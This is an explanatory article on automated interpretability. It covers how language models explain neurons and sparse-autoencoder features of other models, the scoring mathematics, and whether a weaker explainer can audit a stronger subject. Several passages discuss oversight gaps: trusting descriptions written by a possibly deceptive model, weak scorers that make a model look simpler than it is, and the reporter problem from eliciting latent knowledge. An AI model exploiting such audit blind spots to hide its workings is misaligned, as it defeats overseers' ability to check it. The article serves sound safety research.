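# Automated interpretability when the subject model is more capable than the explainer

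## How language models explain the internals of other models

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another language model respond to. It is a branch of interpretability research, which studies the numbers inside a neural network to work out how it reaches its output. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Its developers choose the data and the training procedure, but training sets the model's millions or billions of internal numbers. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* (2024) points out that engineers can assess a car's safety from the specifications of its components, but nobody can yet do the same for a neural network.

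The method needs at least a subject model, which is under study, and an explainer, which writes the descriptions. When OpenAI introduced the method in 2023, the explainer was GPT-4, then its best model, and the subject was GPT-2, from 2019. In most later work, the explainer has also been more capable than the subject. Researchers know much less about what happens when the subject is more capable, which is the situation anyone faces when studying the best model in existence.

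### Neurons, activations and the need for automation

A language model is a stack of layers, each of which takes in numbers, combines them and passes the results to the next. A neuron is a single unit in a layer. For each token the model processes, the neuron combines numbers from other units into one number, called its activation. On a sentence of twenty tokens, a neuron produces twenty activations, perhaps nineteen zeros and one large value at the word "Toyota". Researchers also use "activation" for the list of numbers that a layer produces at a token.

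As Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out, researchers can record every neuron in a language model at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input. It is harder to work out what a neuron's activity represents. Traditionally, a person collected the texts on which a neuron was most active and looked for what they had in common, which is feasible for a few dozen neurons.

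GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 307,200 of these neurons, with 6,400 in each of its 48 layers (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, 2023). At ten minutes per neuron, one person would need about twenty-five years of full-time work to get through them, and GPT-2 XL is tiny by current standards. OpenAI said it automated the job because manual inspection does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters.

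### The 2023 method, step by step

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They first ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded each neuron's activation at each token. For each neuron, they then selected the five excerpts containing its highest activations.

The explainer, GPT-4, received those excerpts as a long list of tokens, each paired with its activation, and wrote a short description of what seemed to activate the neuron. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* reproduces a typical description, for a neuron that fires on references to movies, characters and entertainment.

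A description like that may sound right but be wrong, so the next step tests it. A third model, the simulator (GPT-4 again), receives the description and fresh excerpts without the activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each token. A model that grades explanations by making predictions from them is called a scorer, and a simulator is a scorer that predicts activation values.

The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones. For real values *a* with mean *ā* and predicted values *p* with mean *p̄*, the formula is

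r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[ Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)² ]

In an invented example, a neuron has the description "names of car makers" and the text is the five tokens "The Toyota and old Saab". The real activations are 0, 8, 0, 1, 6, and the simulator predicts 0, 9, 1, 0, 3. The real values average 3 and the predictions 2.6. Subtracting the averages leaves −3, 5, −3, −2, 3 for the real values and −2.6, 6.4, −1.6, −2.6, 0.4 for the predictions. Multiplying these pair by pair and adding the products gives 51. The squares add up to 56 and 57.2, and the square root of their product is about 56.6, so the score is 51 / 56.6, or about 0.90. The simulator badly underestimated "Saab" but still scored well because its predictions were mostly high where the real activations were high and low where they were low. Correlation also ignores scale, so doubling every prediction would leave the score at 0.90.

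A perfect score is 1, and predictions with no linear relation to the real values score around 0. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that in practice the score covers ten excerpts, five on which the neuron is highly active and five chosen at random. *Automated Interpretability*, a walk-through of the method by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), notes that neurons fire rarely, so random text alone would contain few activations to predict. The OpenAI team also had a more demanding test, which puts the predicted activations into GPT-2 and checks the effect on its output, but it took a lot of compute and they relied mostly on correlation.

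### What the first run found

OpenAI published a description and a score for all 307,200 neurons. Over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8; Huang and colleagues put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6 percent of the total. According to OpenAI, a description that scores this high accounts for most of what the neuron does when it is most active. OpenAI also said that most of these neurons were not very interesting and that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. People wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did.

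Lee and colleagues reran the procedure on neurons drawn at random from every layer, with GPT-4 as explainer and a cheaper model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, as simulator. The average score was about 0.12. They were mainly interested in how the prompt affected scores. With the original list of tokens and activations, GPT-3.5 as explainer averaged 0.096 on random neurons. When they instead showed it the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, its average rose to 0.125, level with GPT-4. The same change made almost no difference to GPT-4's own scores, so at least some of the difference between the stronger and weaker explainers came from how well each handled an awkward format. However, all these scores are low, and both explainers mostly failed even when GPT-3.5 matched GPT-4.

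In remarks to TechCrunch, which Slashdot reposted in *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*, Jeff Wu of OpenAI gave two reasons for the failures. He said that many neurons are active on five or six different things with no discernible pattern, and that others have a pattern GPT-4 could not find. The test's design allows a third possibility, that the explainer finds the right rule but the simulator cannot apply it. A low score alone does not show which of these happened. This ambiguity becomes a problem when the subject is a strong model, because a neuron with no simple meaning and a neuron whose meaning is beyond the explainer produce the same low score.

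### From neurons to features

Wu's first reason is a general problem. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common, and are called polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an Anthropic study of a very small language model, describes the standard example, a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. No short description fits that neuron, so a better explainer would not find one.

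The superposition hypothesis is the leading explanation for why one neuron responds to many concepts. It holds that a network has use for far more concepts than it has neurons, so training spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. If that is right, features are better units to describe than neurons. A feature is a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons that represents one concept. The activations at a token can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and a feature is a direction in that space.

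Bills and colleagues had already searched for directions in GPT-2 that are easier to explain than single neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to raise the explanation's score, and repeated. According to Atkinson and Feucht, the average score rose to 0.718 in the layer Bills and colleagues tested, compared with 0.147 for that layer's ordinary neurons. But this method selects for directions that GPT-4 can describe, which are not necessarily the ones important to GPT-2's computation.

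The tool that took over was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns a large set of features directly from recorded activations, without any explainer in the loop. It rewrites the list of activations at a token, *x*, as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *f* measures how active that feature is at this token, and *b* is a constant. Training minimises the squared difference between *x* and the sum, plus a penalty proportional to the total of the *f*'s. The penalty pushes most of the *f*'s to zero, so only a few features are active at any token. The number of features, *n*, is usually much larger than the number of neurons. Bricken and colleagues studied a model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They extracted 4,096 features in the run they examined most closely and up to 131,072 in others.

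A feature's activation is one number per token, like a neuron's, so the 2023 method works on features with little change. The explainer in the Anthropic study was Claude 2, then the company's main model. For each feature, Claude 2 received 49 examples, ranging from the feature's strongest activations down to random text, with activations rounded to whole numbers from 0 to 9. Ten of the examples showed the tokens that activated the feature most strongly in other contexts, to guard against descriptions that mention only a word when the context matters too. Claude 2 then predicted activations on 60 more examples in a new conversation.

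Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied SAEs to a commercial product, Claude 3 Sonnet. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features. Roughly 65 percent of these never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million to describe. One feature that became famous fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and other languages, and on pictures of the bridge, although the team trained the SAE only on text. When they forced the feature to ten times its maximum value, Sonnet began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. For this feature, the plain-language label matched both the inputs that activated it and its effect on the model's output.

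### Who explained whom

In that study's quantitative comparison, Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations and predicted activations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features scored clearly higher. Anthropic did not disclose the size of either model, but the explainer was again clearly stronger than the subject, Sonnet. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog note named after the paper, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, placed Sonnet midway between the cheap Haiku and the "GPT-4-class Opus". The gap between Opus and Sonnet was much smaller than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-2, or between Claude 2 and a one-layer network. The 100 features were also a small sample out of millions.

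Public databases show the same pattern. Neuronpedia, a website that collects features and their descriptions, still offers OpenAI's 2023 prompt. Its *oai_token-act-pair* page shows GPT-4o using that prompt to explain features of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, and its *np_max-act* page shows Gemini 2.5 Flash explaining Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters. Besides quality, there is a practical reason for this pattern. An SAE needs the subject's activations, which outside researchers can get only for models whose parameters are public, and the parameters of most of the strongest models are not.

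Later work still uses the same basic method. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) applied it to millions of SAE features across several subject models. In *SAEVerbalizer* (August 2026), Meng, Guo and colleagues wrote that explaining such features still depends mainly on external observation, meaning the texts on which a feature fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026) uses two open models, with 32 billion and 24 billion parameters, to write descriptions and test each other's. Its scorers predict only whether a feature fires, which is simpler than predicting a value for every token.

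### Three meanings of "more capable"

GPT-4 is more capable than GPT-2 on any measure. Comparing more closely matched models takes more care, because "more capable" can mean at least three things.

One way to compare the capability of the explainer and the subject is by parameter count. GPT-2 XL, the subject, has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI has not published the figure for GPT-4, the explainer, but Atkinson and Feucht repeat an outside estimate of about 1.75 trillion, which would make it more than a thousand times larger. Parameter count is convenient for experiments because researchers can plot results against size within a family of models trained alike. It is misleading across families because a newer model with better training often outperforms an older one several times its size. Most commercial developers also keep the number secret.

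Capability can also be measured by task performance. GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top tenth of test takers, which Lee and colleagues cite as a sign of its abilities, and GPT-2 could not have done this. But explaining features takes different skills. An explainer has to identify what a handful of excerpts have in common, and a simulator has to apply a one-sentence description token by token. Even if the subject is far better at proving theorems, the explainer could easily recognize that a feature fires on French legal prose. The useful quantity is therefore the capability gap, the amount by which the subject outperforms the explainer or the scorer on the tasks relevant to the feature being explained.

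The last meaning concerns concepts that the subject has learned and the explainer lacks. The explainer cannot describe such a concept however many excerpts it gets. OpenAI listed a related limit of its method, that a neuron could represent a concept that people do not understand or have no words for. A feature from Claude 3 Sonnet illustrates how this might happen. It fires on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in Python and on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on the same typo in an English sentence. It also fires on division by zero and other invalid operations, and Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents errors in code. Opus and the human researchers could read the code and see the errors. An explainer that could not program would probably write "computer code", which is true but leaves out the errors.

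An explainer can also miss a concept that it is able to understand. Bricken and colleagues found three features in their one-layer model that fire on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. One fired more on letters and another on digits, but the third followed no obvious rule. A token that encodes six spaces in a row gave them the clue that the third feature fires on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. The researchers were far more capable than a one-layer network by any general standard, but they still had to investigate to identify what it had learned. Once they had the idea, they could state it in a sentence and check it with a few lines of code.

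A conceptual gap can arise because the explainer failed to notice something, or because it could not follow the feature's rule even if the rule were written out. More examples, better tools or a lucky hint can close the first kind of gap but do little for the second. How often features of the second kind occur in strong models is an empirical question, and it is difficult to answer because the available explainers would miss those features.

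### Why the direction of the gap matters in practice

When OpenAI announced the 2023 work, it argued that the approach would keep pace with AI because better models would write better explanations. This is reasonable to expect when the subject model is fixed, as with GPT-2. But subject models also improve, and the same announcement reported that the technique worked poorly on larger models.

GPT-4 was the explainer in May 2023 and the subject thirteen months later, when OpenAI extracted 16 million features from it. OpenAI illustrated those features with documents that activate them, but said it had no good way to check whether an interpretation was valid. It also estimated that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. Anthropic was in a similar position in 2024. It could use Opus to explain Sonnet, but had no better model to explain Opus.

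A laboratory with a new best model can use an older model as the explainer, use a copy of the new one, or wait for a successor. Waiting defeats much of the purpose, since OpenAI's stated aim was to interpret its largest models to detect safety problems both before and after deployment. Using a copy has become a serious option. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a recent tool of this sort, which turns a frontier model's activations into fluent English. But if the new model might be deceptive, it is strange to trust a description written by the same model. Bills and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2023 and considered deliberately using an explainer weaker than its subject. In a passage that The Decoder quotes, they hoped that "smaller trustworthy models for assistance" might be enough for a full audit, or might at least teach researchers how to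 build a better one.

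## Theoretical arguments about whether an explainer must match its subject

Whether a small trusted model could audit a larger one depends on what makes explaining difficult. On the threshold view, an explainer with a certain minimum ability is good enough, however capable the subject becomes. On the relative view, the required ability rises with the subject's, so an explainer good enough for GPT-2 will fail on a much stronger model.

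In May 2023, ViktorThink (2023) posted *New OpenAI Paper* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. The post linked to OpenAI's work on GPT-2 the day after its release and asked readers for their thoughts. One commenter answered that interpreting a model takes a larger model, and that this did not look safe. They later said they meant the general direction of research, not this experiment. They didn't explain the danger, but one possible danger is that if interpreting a model always takes a stronger model, nothing can interpret the strongest one, and people would be relying on that model to explain all the others.

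### More parts or harder parts

The threshold view, proposed in a reply, is that an explainer does have to reach some level of capability, but there is no reason for that level to rise with the size of the subject. A larger network has more neurons and more circuits (groups of neurons that carry out a computation together), so explaining all of it takes more work, but that doesn't make any single explanation more complicated.

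The reply's author later offered a toy example in which every neuron performs one elementary operation, such as "and" or "or", on two neurons in the layer below. Describing a neuron in layer 6 purely in terms of the input means tracing it back to as many as 2⁶ = 64 input values. For a neuron in layer 32, the figure is 2³², or about 4.3 billion, counting repeats, and nobody could write or read a description that long. But someone who already understands everything in layer 31 can describe the same neuron in a few words, as "this and that", which is no longer than the description of a neuron in layer 1.

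If this is right, explaining a huge model mostly takes labor. Another comment in *New OpenAI Paper* sketched how the work might go. Researchers would divide the network into pieces and analyze a few by hand, recording every step. They would then give GPT-4 the written procedure, data-analysis tools and access to GPT-2's parameters so that it could analyze the remaining pieces the same way. The commenter thought many undergraduates could do this too, though more slowly and perhaps less reliably, with a smart person still directing the work. The undergraduates would have to be able to follow the procedure, but they wouldn't have to be as clever as the network.

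Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that it is very hard to make progress on a complex system without some part of it that you understand and can build on.

However, the standard method of automated interpretability doesn't build on explanations of earlier layers. The explainer sees only pieces of text and the activations of one neuron or feature. OpenAI listed as a limitation that its procedure describes a neuron as a function of the original text and doesn't try to explain the mechanism behind the neuron's behavior. In the toy network, this means asking for the 4.3-billion-input description. OpenAI also suggested that its technique may have done worse on larger models because their later layers are harder to explain, which is what the toy network would lead us to expect of any method that skips the layers in between. So even if the threshold view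 is correct about how networks are built, it may offer little reassurance to anyone using the 2023 method.

Working upward layer by layer also has problems. A neuron in GPT-2 XL takes in 1,600 numbers, and neurons in wider models take in more. Sparse autoencoders make this more manageable because only a few features are active at any token, though that can still mean dozens. Errors also accumulate. If each layer's explanation loses 5 percent of what the layer does and the losses multiply, 0.95³², or about 19 percent, remains after 32 layers. With a loss of 1 percent per layer, about 72 percent remains. These rates are invented, and real errors might partly cancel out or might be much worse. But explanations with an average score of about 0.12, which Lee and colleagues found for GPT-2 XL, are a poor basis for explaining the second layer, let alone the thirty-second.

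The commenter who proposed the GPT-4 plan was skeptical of it for a different reason. Each piece of the network might need its own kind of analysis, leaving no general procedure to hand over to GPT-4. Or a few procedures might cover the whole network, and running them on every piece would then teach researchers nothing new. Either way, the plan would produce a lot of data of no particular value.

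### Why a smarter subject might be harder to read

The commenter who had called for a larger explainer thought the burden of proof lay with the other side. Their intuition was that a larger, smarter mind uses more sophisticated algorithms, so analyzing it takes proportionally more intelligence. They gave the example of arguing with people less practiced in debate. When the commenter says "A then B", the other person may hear "A and B", "A or B", or just "A". The listener picks up individual claims but misses how they are connected, and examining each claim more closely doesn't help.

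The defender of the threshold view replied that you can always break the argument down further. Someone who understands "A", "B", "or" and "not" can practice with "not A" until it feels like a simple statement, C. They can then move on to "C or B", which is logically equivalent to "if A then B". The defender said this method works, though it can be exhausting.

A student can check every line of a proof and still not understand why it works or how anyone came up with it. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram gives a reason to expect this gap between checking and understanding to grow with capability. Many processes are computationally irreducible, meaning that in general the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. They still contain pockets where a shortcut exists, and brains rely on finding those shortcuts. Wolfram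 imagines that bigger brains might get their abilities from holding more in mind at once. If so, a strong model could rely on a regularity that only becomes visible when forty things are considered together, and a weaker explainer could confirm each of the forty without ever seeing the regularity.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Labeling one feature requires understanding one part of the model, but working out whether a model is misleading its users probably requires recognizing that many steps, each innocent on its own, add up to deception. The relative view is more convincing for that second task.

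The extreme form of the relative view is an old quip that a commenter in the thread brought up: if the human brain were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand it. The commenter didn't believe it, and pointed to quines, programs that print their own source code. A quine shows that a system can contain a complete description of itself without being larger than itself, but not that the system understands the description. The commenter acknowledged this gap by asking where reciting ends and understanding begins. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* addresses the broader claim that interpretability cannot succeed in any meaningful sense. Its author is wary of dismissing whole fields after seeing unfashionable ones, such as reinforcement learning, suddenly become popular. That is a fair reason to keep working on interpretability, but it doesn't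 establish how capable the explainer has to be.

The two views can be reconciled if each feature has its own threshold of explainer capability, set by the difficulty of the concept it represents. A subtle property of mathematical proofs would then require a more capable explainer than French legal prose, whichever model the features came from. A more capable subject would still have plenty of easy features, but it would also have more that a given explainer could not explain. The important questions would be what share of features is too hard and whether that share includes the ones an auditor cares about.

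The explainer's ability may also not be the only thing that matters. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that a model explains itself better than other models explain it, including more capable ones. Neither side in 2023 had considered this possibility.

### A middle range

A later suggestion, offered as a personal opinion and not as the field's consensus, is that interpretability works best on models in a middle range of capability. Models below roughly the level of GPT-2 are too primitive to process text in ways that people find natural, so the usual intuitions fail, and lessons from these models may not carry over to larger ones. Experiments on more capable models take more time and computing power, and require larger sparse autoencoders.

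There is also a mathematical reason to expect trouble at the upper end. A network can store more features than it has dimensions if their directions are nearly perpendicular, because such features interfere with each other very little. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Doubling the network's width roughly squares the number available, so room for a million features becomes room for a trillion. This is a limit on what the network could store, not an estimate of what it learns. More features alone would only mean more parts, which the threshold view already accepts. The relative view gets support from the further claim that the additional features will also be more complex and finer-grained. That claim doesn't follow from the geometry, but it seems plausible, since a model with room for a thousand features about contract law can draw distinctions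 that a model with room for three cannot.

An explainer can be far more capable than its subject and still struggle to understand it. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describe this happening when they studied small networks that classify handwritten digits. If the network connects pixels directly to answers, the analysis is fairly straightforward because each pixel counts for or against each digit. With a single layer of neurons in between, those neurons appear inscrutable. The researchers found the problem harder than expected and moved on to language models. Their experience is hard for both views to explain, because the obstacle seems to have been how unfamiliar the network's solution was.

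An even older version of the idea is a graph that one interpretability researcher drew for a talk in about 2017. The researcher later asked people not to take it too seriously, but still thought that in some cases models become harder to understand and then easier. This may be because a mediocre model gets by on a mess of half-working rules, while a better one learns the clean concept that people use. A much better model might then learn concepts that people don't have.

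Vision models provide some evidence on whether people find more advanced networks harder to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* measured how well people could interpret 767 units from nine models, using more than 120,000 responses. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made units easier to interpret, and none of the nine models was more interpretable than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. The threshold view roughly predicts that size would have no effect. But the newest models appeared somewhat less interpretable than older designs, which fits the relative view better. Since the explainers were people and the subjects processed images, neither result applies directly to one language model interpreting another.

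### Three places where an explanation can fail

The LessWrong exchange was about the explainer, but in practice researchers see a score. A low score can have any of three causes, each needing a different remedy: the explainer missed the pattern, no short description exists, or the scorer could not apply a correct description.

When an explainer misses a pattern, a better explainer or a better procedure can help. OpenAI raised its explanation scores by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples, checking how the neuron responded to them, and having GPT-4 revise the explanation. The corrections come from the subject model's responses, so even a weaker explainer could learn from them.

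The lack of a short description is harder to fix. A commenter in the 2023 thread predicted that GPT-6, then hypothetical, would probably be able to explain all of its own neurons with scores above 0.5. Someone replied that this assumes the task is possible, which is doubtful when neurons mix several concepts. A more capable explainer cannot find a short description if none exists. The options are to allow longer descriptions or to choose better units, which sparse autoencoders are designed to find.

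A scorer sometimes fails to apply a correct description only because the wording is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues give the example "years between 2000 and 2003", which some readers will take to include the endpoints and others will not. They chose to include them, and remarked that explanations often need explanations of their own. In more serious cases, the wording is clear but the scorer still can't tell which texts the description fits.

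Researchers can separate these causes by changing one model at a time. If a stronger scorer gives the same description a higher score, the old scorer was partly responsible for the low score. If a stronger explainer raises the score but a stronger scorer doesn't, the old explainer missed something. When the subject is the best model available, researchers can make either swap only with a copy of the subject.

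### How a weak scorer limits the score

It is possible to work out how much a scorer's weakness costs. Take a feature that is either on or off in each test case, and a scorer that reads the description and predicts "on" or "off". Four quantities determine the score:

- *q*, the base rate, is the share of test cases in which the feature is on.
- *t*, the hit rate, is the share of "on" cases that the scorer predicts correctly.
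- *f*, the false-alarm rate, is the share of "off" cases in which the scorer wrongly predicts "on".
- *s* is the share of all cases in which the scorer predicts "on", so *s* = *qt* + (1 − *q*)*f*.

The explanation score is the correlation between the feature and the predictions, which equals their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Counting "on" as 1 and "off" as 0, the covariance is the share of cases where both are 1, minus the product of their averages:

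qt − qs = qt − q[qt + (1 − q)f] = q(1 − q)(t − f)

An on-off quantity with average *m* has standard deviation √[m(1 − m)]. Dividing gives

r = q(1 − q)(t − f) / √[q(1 − q) × s(1 − s)] = (t − f) × √[q(1 − q) / (s(1 − s))]

Whether the description is true affects the score only through *t* and *f*, which depend on how well the scorer uses the description. If the scorer predicts "on" equally often whether the feature is on or off, then *t* = *f* and the score is zero, even for a perfect description.

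Suppose a feature fires only on 2001 and 2002, the test covers the six years from 1999 to 2004, and the explainer writes "years between 2000 and 2003", meaning to exclude the endpoints. A scorer that includes them predicts "on" for four years. It correctly includes both years on which the feature fires, so *t* = 1, and wrongly adds two of the other four, so *f* = 0.5. With *q* = 1/3, *s* is 2/3, the square root equals 1, and the score is 0.50, half what it would be if the scorer had read "between" as the explainer meant it.

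Suppose a strong chess model has a feature that fires on forced wins, which are positions where the side to move can win whatever the opponent does. Half of the test positions are forced wins, so *q* = 0.5. The correct description is "forced wins". A shallower candidate is "the side to move is attacking the enemy king", which is easy to recognize and true of many forced wins, but also of many other positions. The rates below are illustrative.

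| Description | Scorer | t | f | s | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced wins (correct) | Weak | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Attacking the king (shallow) | Weak | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Attacking the king (shallow) | Strong | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Forced wins (correct) | Strong | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

The weak scorer has the concept of a forced win but can't calculate far enough to find one, so its predictions from the correct description are only a little better than guessing. The shallow description gets 0.31 from either scorer because both can detect an attack on the king, and the errors come from the description. The correct description therefore scores much higher than the shallow one with the strong scorer, but lower with the weak one.

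When *q* is 0.5 and the scorer is equally accurate on both kinds of position, the score simplifies to 2*t* − 1. The correct description then scores higher than the shallow one once the scorer judges about 66 percent of positions correctly, up from 60 percent in this example. So a fairly small improvement in the scorer could change which description a researcher believes.

The base rate also affects the scores. If only 1 percent of positions were forced wins and the hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, the correct description would score 0.38 with the strong scorer and 0.04 with the weak one, and the shallow description would score 0.06. The order would be unchanged, but even the strong scorer would give the correct description a mediocre score, because its few false alarms would outnumber the real cases. Scores from tests with different mixes of text are therefore hard to compare.

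Graded predictions, such as a simulator's, are still subject to the ceiling. A scorer's correlation with the activation can be at most the square root of the share of the activation's variance that the scorer can predict from what it knows. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes other ways to evaluate explanations, but the same difficulty applies whenever a model has to decide which texts a description fits.

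The damage is greater when researchers use scores to choose between explanations. A natural refinement is to have the explainer write several candidates and keep the one that scores best. In the chess example, researchers using a weak scorer this way would discard the right answer and count the change from 0.20 to 0.31 as an improvement. Training the explainer to write high-scoring descriptions would be worse, because it would learn not to propose the right answer at all. Bills and colleagues applied a similar selection to the features themselves when they searched for high-scoring directions.

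These errors are all biased toward concepts the scorer can handle, so they won't average out over thousands of features. A catalog built this way would make a strong model look less sophisticated than it is. Underestimating a model is a bad way for a safety audit to be wrong, because a label like "attacking the king" sounds reasonable and gives auditors no reason to look further.

The formula also makes it harder to use scores to decide between the threshold and relative views. If researchers keep the scorer fixed while the subject improves, average scores can fall even when every explanation is correct, so a falling score may reflect the scorer's limits rather than the explainer's.

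### When only the subject knows

Chess makes this problem look milder than it is, because researchers can replace the weak scorer with a chess engine. Suppose instead that a model has a feature for chemical compounds that are toxic to humans, based on signs that no chemist has noticed. To test the description "toxic compounds", researchers need to know when the feature is on and which compounds really are toxic. They can get the first from the subject, but for compounds that nobody has tested, a weak scorer can only guess at the second.

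This is a form of eliciting latent knowledge, a problem that the Alignment Research Center described in 2021. Latent knowledge is information that a model uses but does not include in its output. The center's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might tamper with the camera so that people watching the screen still see the diamond in place, but the system's internal calculations could reflect the tampering. The people would like to train a second component, called a reporter, to use the system's latent knowledge to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

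The obvious way to train the reporter is to reward it for correct answers in cases where people know the answer, but two very different reporters would earn that reward. One translates the system's internal information into plain language. The other predicts what a person looking at the screen would believe and reports that. The person's belief is correct in every training case, so the two give identical answers and training does not favor the first. Their answers differ only when the person is fooled, which is the situation the reporter was supposed to help with.

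An explainer is in the same position as the reporter. Researchers can train or select it on features whose meaning they and their scorers can check. An explainer that describes what each feature represents will do well, and so will one that describes what the feature would appear to represent to someone with the scorer's abilities. In the chess example, if every test position is either a win in two moves or plainly not a win, "forced wins" and "positions that look winning to a weak player" get the same score. The two explanations differ on a win that takes fifteen moves, but the weak scorer can't label that position, and adding more easy positions would not distinguish them. OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness when it warned that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation.

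An explainer may be able to give the correct description of a feature without anyone being able to confirm that it has. A more capable explainer doesn't solve this problem, since greater ability could make it better at describing the feature or better at anticipating the scorer. The problem remains even if the threshold view is entirely right, and even if the explainer is a copy of the subject.

For some features, researchers can obtain information that the explainer lacks. They can have a strong program play out chess positions to see who wins, or send compounds to a laboratory for testing. In both cases, they can check an answer that nobody could have produced. They can also change the feature and observe the effect on the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on periods. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be counting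 sentences. Both descriptions predict the same activations, but altering the neuron should have different effects depending on which description is correct.

The threshold view also suggests tracing how the subject computes the feature from earlier ones. If the supposed toxicity feature combined features for known toxic structures, that would be evidence for the label that doesn't depend on the scorer's judgment of any compound. But the feature is most useful if it relies on signs that chemists have missed. In that case, the earlier features would need explaining too, and the same explainer would lack the same information.

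## Experiments on explanation quality as models grow

Researchers can test the threshold and relative views by changing the size of one model at a time and measuring how the quality of the explanations changes. Several groups have done this since 2023, but nearly always with an explainer at least roughly as capable as the subject.

### Larger subjects, lower scores

Bills and colleagues varied the size of the subject, the explainer and the simulator in separate experiments. Scores rose slowly as the explainer improved, but fell much faster as the subject grew. Atkinson and Feucht use the word "plummet" for this drop. Scores also fell in later layers, which fits OpenAI's suggestion that those layers were why larger models did worse.

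This seems to be weaker evidence for the relative view than it first appears. GPT-4 was more capable than every subject it explained, though its lead shrank as the subjects grew. If the size of the lead were what mattered, weakening the explainer should have lowered explanation quality about as much as strengthening the subject did, but it lowered it much less. The comparison is rough because the two changes have no common unit of capability, but it suggests that the larger subjects had neurons that any explainer would have found harder to describe.

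Human explanations of GPT-2 neurons scored only slightly higher than GPT-4's, with an average of 0.18 compared with 0.15 on a scale that runs to 1, according to *用 AI 來解釋 AI* ("Using AI to explain AI"), a set of lecture slides from National Taiwan University. Since human explanations closed so little of the gap to a perfect score, most of that gap had some other cause, such as neurons with no short description or a simulator that couldn't use a good description.

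The same slides show two neurons where people saw something that GPT-4 missed. GPT-4 described one as responding to "words related to general concepts, titles, and partial terms", an explanation that scored 0.14, but the neuron fires after a typo. It described the other as responding to numbers, ordinal terms and possessives, but that neuron fires when a text breaks a pattern. GPT-4 can recognize typos, but it seems to have looked for a theme in the words where the neuron fired, when the clue was in the words before them.

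Explanation scores also depend on the subject's architecture. OpenAI raised them by training subjects with different activation functions, the formulas that turn a neuron's input into its activation. So the same explainer's explanations could score differently for two subjects of similar ability.

Even GPT-4's highest-scoring explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL were often wrong. Huang and colleagues tested these explanations by treating each one as a prediction of when its neuron would fire. The neurons fired in 64 percent of the cases where the explanations predicted they would, and the explanations predicted half of the actual activations.

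### How mixed neurons pull down the average

A newer result suggests one way that scores could fall even if the explainer's ability relative to the subject model stayed the same. Amil Dravid and colleagues studied "Rosetta neurons", which respond to similar inputs in independently trained models. The language models they studied had up to 30 billion parameters. According to The Brief (2026), a digest of new research, larger models have more Rosetta neurons, but the number grows more slowly than the total number of neurons, so they make up a shrinking share. Rosetta neurons also become more selective for a single concept in larger models, while the other neurons do not. The researchers attribute this split to competition for a limited number of neurons.

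This can lower the average explanation score even as the number of good explanations rises. Suppose a hypothetical model has 100,000 neurons, of which 10,000 have one clear meaning. Explanations of the clear neurons average 0.6 and explanations of the rest average 0.1, so the overall average is 0.15. A model with ten times as many neurons might have 50,000 clear ones, with explanations that average 0.7. If explanations of the rest still average 0.1, the overall average falls to 0.13, even though five times as many neurons have clear meanings. That drop is small, and a steep one would require the clear neurons' share to shrink faster or the other neurons to become harder to describe.

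The Brief concludes that interpretability improves with scale. That is fair for the Rosetta neurons, but an auditor who needs to understand the whole model would also have to interpret the other neurons, which are a growing majority.

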